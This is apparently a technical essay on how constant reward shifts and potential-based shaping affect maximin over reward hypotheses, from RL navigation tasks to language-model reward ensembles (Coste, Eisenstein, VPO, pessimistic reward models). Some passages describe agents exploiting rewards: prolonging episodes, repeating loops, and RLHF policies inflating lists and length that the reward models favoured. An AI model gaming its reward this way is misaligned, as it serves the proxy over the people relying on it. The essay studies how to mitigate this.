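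Another solution is to send every finished run to one common absorbing state and keep counting until step T. All runs that finish in time then have the same end term, which becomes part of the offset. Canonaco and colleagues prove a related result, that in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon. In a navigation task with eight rooms, ordinary shaping performed better than a method that avoids the end-term bias by training a second agent, which takes twice the computation.

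If every hypothesis assigns zero reward to the absorbing state, none can include a constant shift that continues there. The hypotheses can still include shaping whose potential is zero in that state. The three routes lead to absorbing states with zero reward, and the offset of 8 leaves that reward at zero.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation-learning method, learns a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming zero, so the reward can reflect whether the expert would want to reach the end. But a learned reward of k per step adds up to a discounted return of k/(1 − γ) from arrival, or 100k when γ = 0.99. If each hypothesis has its own learned k, small errors in k can produce large differences between the hypotheses' return levels.

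### Unequal episodes and fragments of behaviour

When episodes don't have to end at the same time, the agent can gain or avoid reward by changing how long an episode lasts. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how positive rewards encourage an agent to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to finish early. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that repeated bonuses in rewards written by language models may lead an agent to delay finishing. A bonus given only once for a milestone can't accumulate, though it can still change which run the agent prefers.

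A reward shift that ends when the episode ends changes how its own hypothesis ranks policies, so demonstrations can provide evidence about the shift. Comparing returns at equal horizons removes that evidence.

Preference learning normally compares returns at equal horizons. A person sees two fragments of behaviour with the same number of steps and picks one, and the algorithm assumes that the probability of each choice depends on the difference in total reward. Adding b to every reward changes both totals by the same amount, so b can't be inferred from the choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this doesn't affect which policies are optimal when all runs from a state have the same length. When lengths can vary, the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies.

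Other shaping is easier to detect, because its effect on a fragment's return usually depends on where the fragment starts and ends. Skalse and colleagues leave open how limits on fragment length affect identifiability in general, but the answer is simple when every state can lead to every other in exactly n steps. Comparisons of n-step fragments then fail to detect shaping only if its potential is the same in every state, in which case it adds the same constant to every reward. These comparisons leave that constant unknown for each hypothesis, and maximin requires it.

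Comparing fragments of different lengths could let us identify a constant b added to every reward. Without discounting, the constant adds 3b to the total reward of a three-step fragment and 2b to that of a two-step one, so we could infer b from the choice probabilities if people judged fragments by total reward.

Knox and colleagues doubt that they do. They compare a car speeding towards a wall that it hasn't hit yet with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Total reward favours the first car, because only the second has lost anything so far, but they expect people to prefer the second. They propose that people judge a fragment by its regret, which for deterministic transitions without discounting is

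V*(s₀) − [R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ) + V*(sₙ)],

where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s. In preferences that they collected from people in a gridworld, regret predicted the choices better than total reward did. This is evidence against relying on fragment comparisons to fix reward levels. People who judge by regret reveal nothing about the offset, whatever the lengths of the fragments.

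The formula also suggests correcting a truncated T-step return by adding γᵀVᵢ*(s_T). Shaping lowers the optimal value of every state by that state's potential, so this addition cancels the end term but leaves the start offset.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when people's preferences are based on regret but the algorithm assumes they are based on total reward. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, because the advantage is the original reward shaped with V* as the potential.

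The learned version can be wrong by a constant. If the error gives some loop a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent may prefer repeating the loop to finishing the task. Knox and colleagues reduce this error by adding zero-reward transitions from an absorbing state to the training data. If the algorithm learned every hypothesis exactly, the best policy under each would be worth 0, so a maximin agent using these rewards would minimise its largest regret. How people judge fragments would then determine the offsets, without the designer choosing them.

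### Long-run average reward

An agent that acts forever can compare policies by their average reward per step, in the limit of long runs. This does remove the effect of shaping, as long as the shaping has no discount factor. Over T steps, terms of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Dividing by T gives

[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)]/T,

which goes to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. Each hypothesis therefore gives every policy the same average before and after shaping, and maximin over these averages is immune to it.

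*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) states the corresponding fact about loops, that shaping leaves their total reward unchanged. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) uses potentials that depend on both states and actions, and proves that an agent can recover the optimal policy whatever the potential.

Constant shifts, unlike shaping, still change the averages. Adding bᵢ to every reward under hypothesis i adds bᵢ to every policy's average. Suppose that each of the three routes leads straight back to s₀, so the agent chooses again at every step. The averages of A, B and S are then 10, 0 and 6 under R₁ and 0, 10 and 6 under R₂, and no potential can change them. Subtracting 8 from every reward under R₁ lowers its averages to 2, −8 and −2, and an agent that must keep to one route switches from S to A as before.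 A constant shift is a special case of shaping with discounting but not without it, because it changes the total reward around a loop and undiscounted shaping does not.

The discount factor also matters if the hypotheses come from a method that assumed one. Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes a policy's long-run average by

−(1 − γ) × (the average potential of the states it visits).

With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with potential 8 loses 0.08 per step. This loss depends on the policy, so it can change the ranking even under one hypothesis. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume discounting, and the hidden shaping could still affect an agent that uses their output to compare long-run averages.

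Dividing the return by the length of a fixed-length episode does not help either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* notes that when all episodes have the same length, maximising average reward is equivalent to maximising the undiscounted sum. The division shrinks the shaping terms and the gaps between policies by the same factor. In a task that continues forever, however, the gaps in average reward stay the same size while the shaping terms disappear.

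Long-run averages are also unaffected by anything that happens only finitely many times. In the original three-route example, the agent receives one reward and then nothing, so every route averages zero under both hypotheses. Similarly, driving through lava once does not lower a robot's long-run average if it survives. Using long-run averages removes the effect of shaping, but this insensitivity is a serious drawback for an agent that is cautious in order to avoid a single harmful mistake.

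### When the worst hypothesis can change at every step

So far, the agent has added up the rewards under each hypothesis and then looked for the worst total. A per-step worst case takes the minimum first and scores a run by

Σₜ γᵗ minᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This is easier to compute, because the minimum is itself a reward function that any ordinary planner can use. However, the shaping terms no longer telescope when summed over time.

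Let γ = 1 and take two identical hypotheses. An agent can reach its goal through m, earning 1 on each of two steps, or through n, earning 0.5 on each. Now shape R₁ with a potential of 3 at m and 0 everywhere else:

| Path | Rewards under shaped R₁ | Rewards under R₂ | Sum of per-step minima | Minimum of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through m | 4, −2 | 1, 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Through n | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

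Shaping cuts the per-step score of the m path from 2 to −1, so the agent takes n, even though the whole-trajectory minimum is still higher for m. The two paths have equal lengths, and the potential is zero at the start and the end, so none of the earlier repairs would have prevented the change.

If two undiscounted hypotheses differ only in that one includes potential-based shaping, a run's per-step score is its unshaped total reward minus the sum of all falls in potential along the way. A rise in potential adds nothing, because the unshaped hypothesis then gives the lower reward. Shaping normally balances penalties for falls in potential with bonuses for rises, but taking the minimum at each step keeps only the penalties.

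A potential shared by all hypotheses is still harmless. The same term F then appears in every reward, and

minᵢ (Rᵢ + F) = F + minᵢ Rᵢ,

so the terms telescope. If both hypotheses have a potential of 3 at m, the minima on that path are 4 and −2, and the total is 2 again.

The designer can also remove the problem with canonical representatives, by shaping each hypothesis before taking the minimum, using its own values under a fixed reference policy as the potential. The two hypotheses then become the same reward, and the agent takes m. Subtracting one total value per hypothesis isn't enough, because the potential at every state now matters. The choice of reference policy also matters more, because it affects which hypothesis is worst at each step.

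Despite this weakness, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule "substantially more robust" than the whole-trajectory minimum when they compared planning methods for the lava robot.

They suggest that the cause is their approximate inference, which represents the posterior by a limited number of sampled reward functions. A per-step planner needs a sample that captures how bad each type of terrain could be, and this can be a different sample for each type, but a whole-trajectory planner needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type at once.

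This difference can be large. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains has an independent 10 per cent chance of looking dangerous in each sample. Among 100 samples, every terrain is almost certain to look dangerous in at least one, but there is only about a 10 per cent chance that all three look dangerous in the same sample.

The explanation is plausible, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. Shaping could also do little harm in their test, because the rewards depended on features of the current cell, while a shaping term generally depends on the next cell too. The sampled rewards could therefore hardly differ by shaping beyond a constant shift. The result supports per-step planning when samples are scarce and the reward family excludes most shaping, but it doesn't show that the rule is safe for rewards with arbitrary potentials.

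In minimax regret, an adversary that chooses a new sample at every step can combine samples that can't all be true, which overestimates the largest regret. As a compromise, the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lets the adversary choose a new sample only every n steps.

In the example above, comparing raw rewards over blocks of two steps would restore the preference for m. On longer runs, hidden shaping would still add γⁿΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) to the return of an n-step block from s to s′ under hypothesis i, so it could affect the choice at any boundary between blocks.

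## Language-model reward ensembles and the unknown shift for each prompt

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that scores answers and is trained on human comparisons of answers. A single reward model may give high scores to some poor answers, so several methods train an ensemble and use the lowest score. This approach is maximin over reward hypotheses, each of which has an unknown offset for every prompt.

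### One unknown number for each prompt

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one. The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. An answer whose reward is 1 higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Adding any number c(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the likelihood of the data doesn't change either.

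Adding c(x) to the reward is shaping in a one-step problem where the prompt x is the start state, the answer is the action, and every answer leads to an end state with potential 0. Shaping adds γ × 0 − Φ(x) to each reward, so Φ(x) = −c(x). The offset is −c(x) for a single prompt and −E[c(x)] for a distribution of prompts. Values fall by the offset, so they rise by c(x) for a single prompt. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) state in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that the shift raises the optimal value by E[c(x)].

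Treating each token as a separate step changes little. The state is then the text so far, and without discounting, the potentials of all partial answers cancel. If the potential is zero once the answer is complete, shaping still changes the answer's total reward by −Φ(x), where x is the prompt.

Each prompt x has its own unknown shift c(x) because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that their analysis extends to comparisons across prompts. Such comparisons could determine how c(x) differs between prompts, leaving one unknown shift per reward model. But it is unclear what an annotator would mean by preferring a summary of one article to a translation of another.

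Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as "factual" or "not factual", avoid the unknown shift for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a developer can combine these models without adjusting them first.

### How a shift changes the lowest score

Suppose two reward models score three answers to one prompt. The last two columns show the lower of each answer's two scores after subtracting 3 from all of model 1's scores or adding 3 to them.

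| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Lowest, model 1 lowered | Lowest, model 1 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Brief | −1 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The rule picks the plain answer with the original scores, the detailed answer when model 1's scores are shifted down, and the brief answer when they are shifted up. All three versions of model 1 fit any set of comparisons equally well. The average score of the two models is highest for the plain answer in all three cases.

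Some methods subtract a multiple λ of the variance across models from the average score. This also depends on the shift. If model i's score is cᵢ(x) + dᵢ(x, y), the variance across models is

Var(cᵢ) + Var(dᵢ) + 2 Cov(cᵢ, dᵢ).

The first term is the same for every answer to the prompt, but the covariance differs between answers. With λ = 0.5, the plain answer originally leads the detailed one, 1 to −0.625. Lowering model 1's scores by 3 puts the detailed answer ahead, −1 to −1.625, because the two models now give the detailed answer the same score.

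If one model's shift for a prompt is low enough, that model gives the lowest score to every answer, so the ensemble chooses the answer that model would choose alone. A different model may determine the choice on the next prompt.

### Minimum for each answer or over expected values

An ensemble usually takes the minimum reward separately for each answer, so the policy maximises E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)]. Maximin over policy values takes the expectation first and maximises minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)]. The second objective depends on the shifts cᵢ(x) only through their averages E[cᵢ(x)], while the first depends on their values at every prompt.

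Suppose two equally likely prompts each have the three answers and original scores above, but model 1's scores are 3 lower on the first prompt and 3 higher on the second. These shifts average to zero, so maximising the minimum expected score across models still selects the plain answer on both prompts, with an expected score of 1 under each model. Taking the minimum across models for each answer instead selects the detailed answer on the first prompt and the brief one on the second. This policy's original scores average only 0.5 under each model.

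Subtracting a common reference from each model's scores has different effects on the two objectives:

| Amount subtracted from model i's scores | Shift left in the minimum over expected values | Shift left in the minimum for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E[cᵢ(x)] | cᵢ(x) |
| Reference policy's average score over all prompts | None | cᵢ(x) − E[cᵢ(x)] |
| Reference answer's score on the same prompt | None | None |

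The offsets cancel here as they do when a policy's value is measured against a reference policy's, which requires averaging both over the same distribution of prompts. On a single prompt, subtracting the reference policy's average score works as well as subtracting a reference answer's score. The choice of reference still matters. With the detailed answer as the reference, the lowest scores become 0 for the detailed answer, −3 for the brief one and −1 for the plain one, so the rule picks the detailed answer.

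### Ensembles with and without centring

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both the minimum for each answer and the variance penalty. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The policy was either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the highest-scoring one, or a model trained with PPO.

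Coste and colleagues don't describe a step that puts the five models on a common level. Ensembles still raised the final gold score in best-of-n sampling by up to about 30 per cent, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew if the models' scores were averaged, but not if the minimum or the variance penalty was used. The final differences between the methods were small. Against single reward models, the average won 57.8 per cent of the time and the minimum won 58.3 per cent. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, to prevent the gold score from falling. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, and performed worse as a result.

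*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute an ensemble needs by putting several linear output layers on one shared network and taking the minimum of their outputs. These outputs can still have different shifts for the same prompt, because each layer can weight the prompt's features differently.

Eisenstein and colleagues address the shift directly. They warn that if the models have different shifts, the minimum and the median across them are "meaningless", and they add a penalty to reward-model training:

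η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]², with η = 0.01,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. For a prompt with one comparison, the penalty is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, however far apart they are. It therefore centres each model on the midpoint of the two answers, which serves as a reference for that prompt. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so its effect on new prompts depends on how the network generalises.

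They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. Ensembles of five shared either a pretraining run or nothing but the data. This table gives the percentage of prompts on which best-of-n sampling beat the original policy, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward | Summarisation, n = 64 | Helpful dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
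| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Same pretraining, average | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Different pretraining, average | 90.0 | 81.6 |

These results are for the largest reward models in the ensembles. With the smallest ones, taking the minimum did slightly better than averaging on summarisation. At least at the largest size, using models from different pretraining runs helped more than taking the minimum instead of the average. The models also differed by more than a shift for each prompt. Two of the largest summarisation models from different pretraining runs picked the same best answer out of 16 only 40 per cent of the time, and a shift can't change which answer a model ranks first.

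### Pessimism over expected values

Zhu and colleagues gave an early theoretical treatment of pessimistic RLHF. They assume that the reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists known features of the prompt and answer, and build a confidence set of weights θ around the best fit to the comparisons. The policy then maximises

min over θ of E[θ · (φ(x, π(x)) − v)],

where v is a fixed reference vector. They construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that trusts the best fit loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons.

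The paper's example of why v matters has one prompt and two answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the answers can identify only the second weight, because the first feature is the same for both. The first weight just shifts both rewards by the same amount. The pessimistic value of each answer is its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty. With v = 0, this penalty grows without limit as λ, a small stabilising constant, approaches zero. With v equal to the second answer's features, the first answer's penalty is at most f, the radius of the confidence set.

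We can work out what this does to the choice. With λ = 0.01 and v = 0, the penalties are about 10.05f for the first answer and 10f for the second. They are large but nearly equal, so the first answer wins if its estimated lead exceeds 0.05f. With v set to the second answer's features, the penalties are about f and 0, so the first answer needs a lead of about f. Uncertainty about the shift has almost eliminated the caution about the difference between the answers. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true for any single θ, but an estimated lead of 0.5f leads the pessimistic agent to opposite choices in the two cases. (They also require the weights to sum to zero, which would fix the level here by making the first answer worth 0, but their formula for the penalty ignores this requirement.)

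They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. With many prompts, this removes the average shift only if the part of v that describes the prompt matches its average over prompts.

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, avoids building a confidence set. Its pessimistic version solves

max over π of min over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α },

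where J is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. If shifts were unrestricted, this minimum would not exist, because subtracting ever larger constants from r lowers J without affecting ℓ. Cen and colleagues therefore consider only rewards that satisfy

E[r(x, y)] = 0, with y drawn from a fixed calibration policy.

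This single equation fixes the average shift over prompts but not the shift for each prompt. VPO needs only the average, because shifts that average zero over prompts change neither J nor ℓ. The average would not be enough for an ensemble that took the lowest score for each answer.

The constraint also removes the need for an explicit reward model in the objective. The resulting loss is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, plus a term that raises the probability of answers from the calibration policy. The choice of zero point therefore pulls the trained policy towards imitating the calibration policy, as with other reference policies. On a test of multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy dropped after 1,000 training iterations, while VPO maintained its accuracy.

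A later tutorial, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), also removes the shift by choosing the class of rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the subtraction into the value function, which then measures the best improvement over the calibration policy.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to be pessimistic before training any policy on it. They solve

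min over r of max over π of { V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + βL(r) },

where V_r is the expected score, L is the reward model's prediction loss on the comparisons, β is its weight, and π ranges over best-of-n policies. The reference π_ref is the language model after supervised fine-tuning. They subtract its value because comparisons depend only on relative scores. Without this term, the reward model could lower all its scores at no cost to its predictions. The method ends with one reward model, so any shift that remains has no effect on the policy trained with it.

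Their main test was summarisation, with another language model judging the results against summaries written by people. These are the percentages of wins:

| Policy | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Best of 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Best of 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 7.2 | 40.8 |

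Pessimism helped best-of-n sampling and made the KL penalty unnecessary for PPO. But the pessimistic model's best result was 40.8, barely higher than the ordinary model's 40.2 with a KL penalty.

### Recent designs that depend less on levels

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses one reward model and penalises answers whose internal representations lie far from those of the pre-RLHF model's answers. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of representations. The method never compares scores across models, so a shift in the reward has no effect.

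For a single reward model, some training algorithms remove the shift automatically. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers to the same prompt, so any c(x) cancels. With an ensemble, taking the lowest score before comparing answers leaves the shifts in place. Subtracting each model's group average before taking the lowest score removes them, but the reference then changes with every group.

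The same paper trains a language model with a judge whose reward is a probability that the answer is correct. The level of this reward is therefore meaningful and can be checked against an answer key. Over 25,600 sampled answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

Calibration in this sense differs from calibrating predicted preferences, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends. Ordinary training labels are the same for a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference, so the paper suggests training on the percentages instead. This should improve the estimated differences between answers, but predicted preferences contain no information about reward levels. The paper estimates uncertainty from the variance across an ensemble or from a Bayesian final layer. If the posterior is Gaussian, the paper's pessimistic reward is the mean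 minus variance/(2β), so it depends on the shifts in the same way as the variance penalty.

### No experiment here isolates the shift

None of these studies separates the effect of the shift from other causes of ensemble failure. Coste and colleagues don't describe any centring, Eisenstein and colleagues report only runs with it, and Xu and colleagues don't vary the reference term in their main experiments.

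The shifts in Coste and colleagues' ensemble can't have been large enough for one model to give the lowest score to every answer on each prompt. If they had been, best-of-n sampling with the minimum would have done about as well as an average single model, and it did clearly better. The five models may have had similar shifts, since they shared their data and pretrained network.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest how much such extreme shifts could lower the win rate. If a randomly chosen model determined the choice on each prompt, taking the minimum over models with different pretraining would lose its advantage over using a single model. Its win rate would fall from 88.3 to about 85.3 per cent on summarisation and from 79.2 to about 77.9 per cent on dialogue.

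The clearest failures they found came from errors shared by all the models in the ensemble, rather than from the unknown shift. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All the models favoured these changes. If every model scores one answer above another, that answer's lowest score is also higher, whatever the shifts, so centring can't correct a shared error. Training for factual accuracy led to similar problems, with summaries becoming shorter and containing fewer numbers. The reward models for that task learned from labels on single answers, which leave no unknown shift.

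Researchers could test the effect of the shifts directly by taking a centred ensemble and adding a random number to each model's scores on each prompt. Every model would keep its accuracy and its ranking of the answers, and the average across models would select the same answers as before. Any change in the quality of the answers selected by the minimum across models would be due to the shifts alone. For best-of-n sampling, this test would require no new training.
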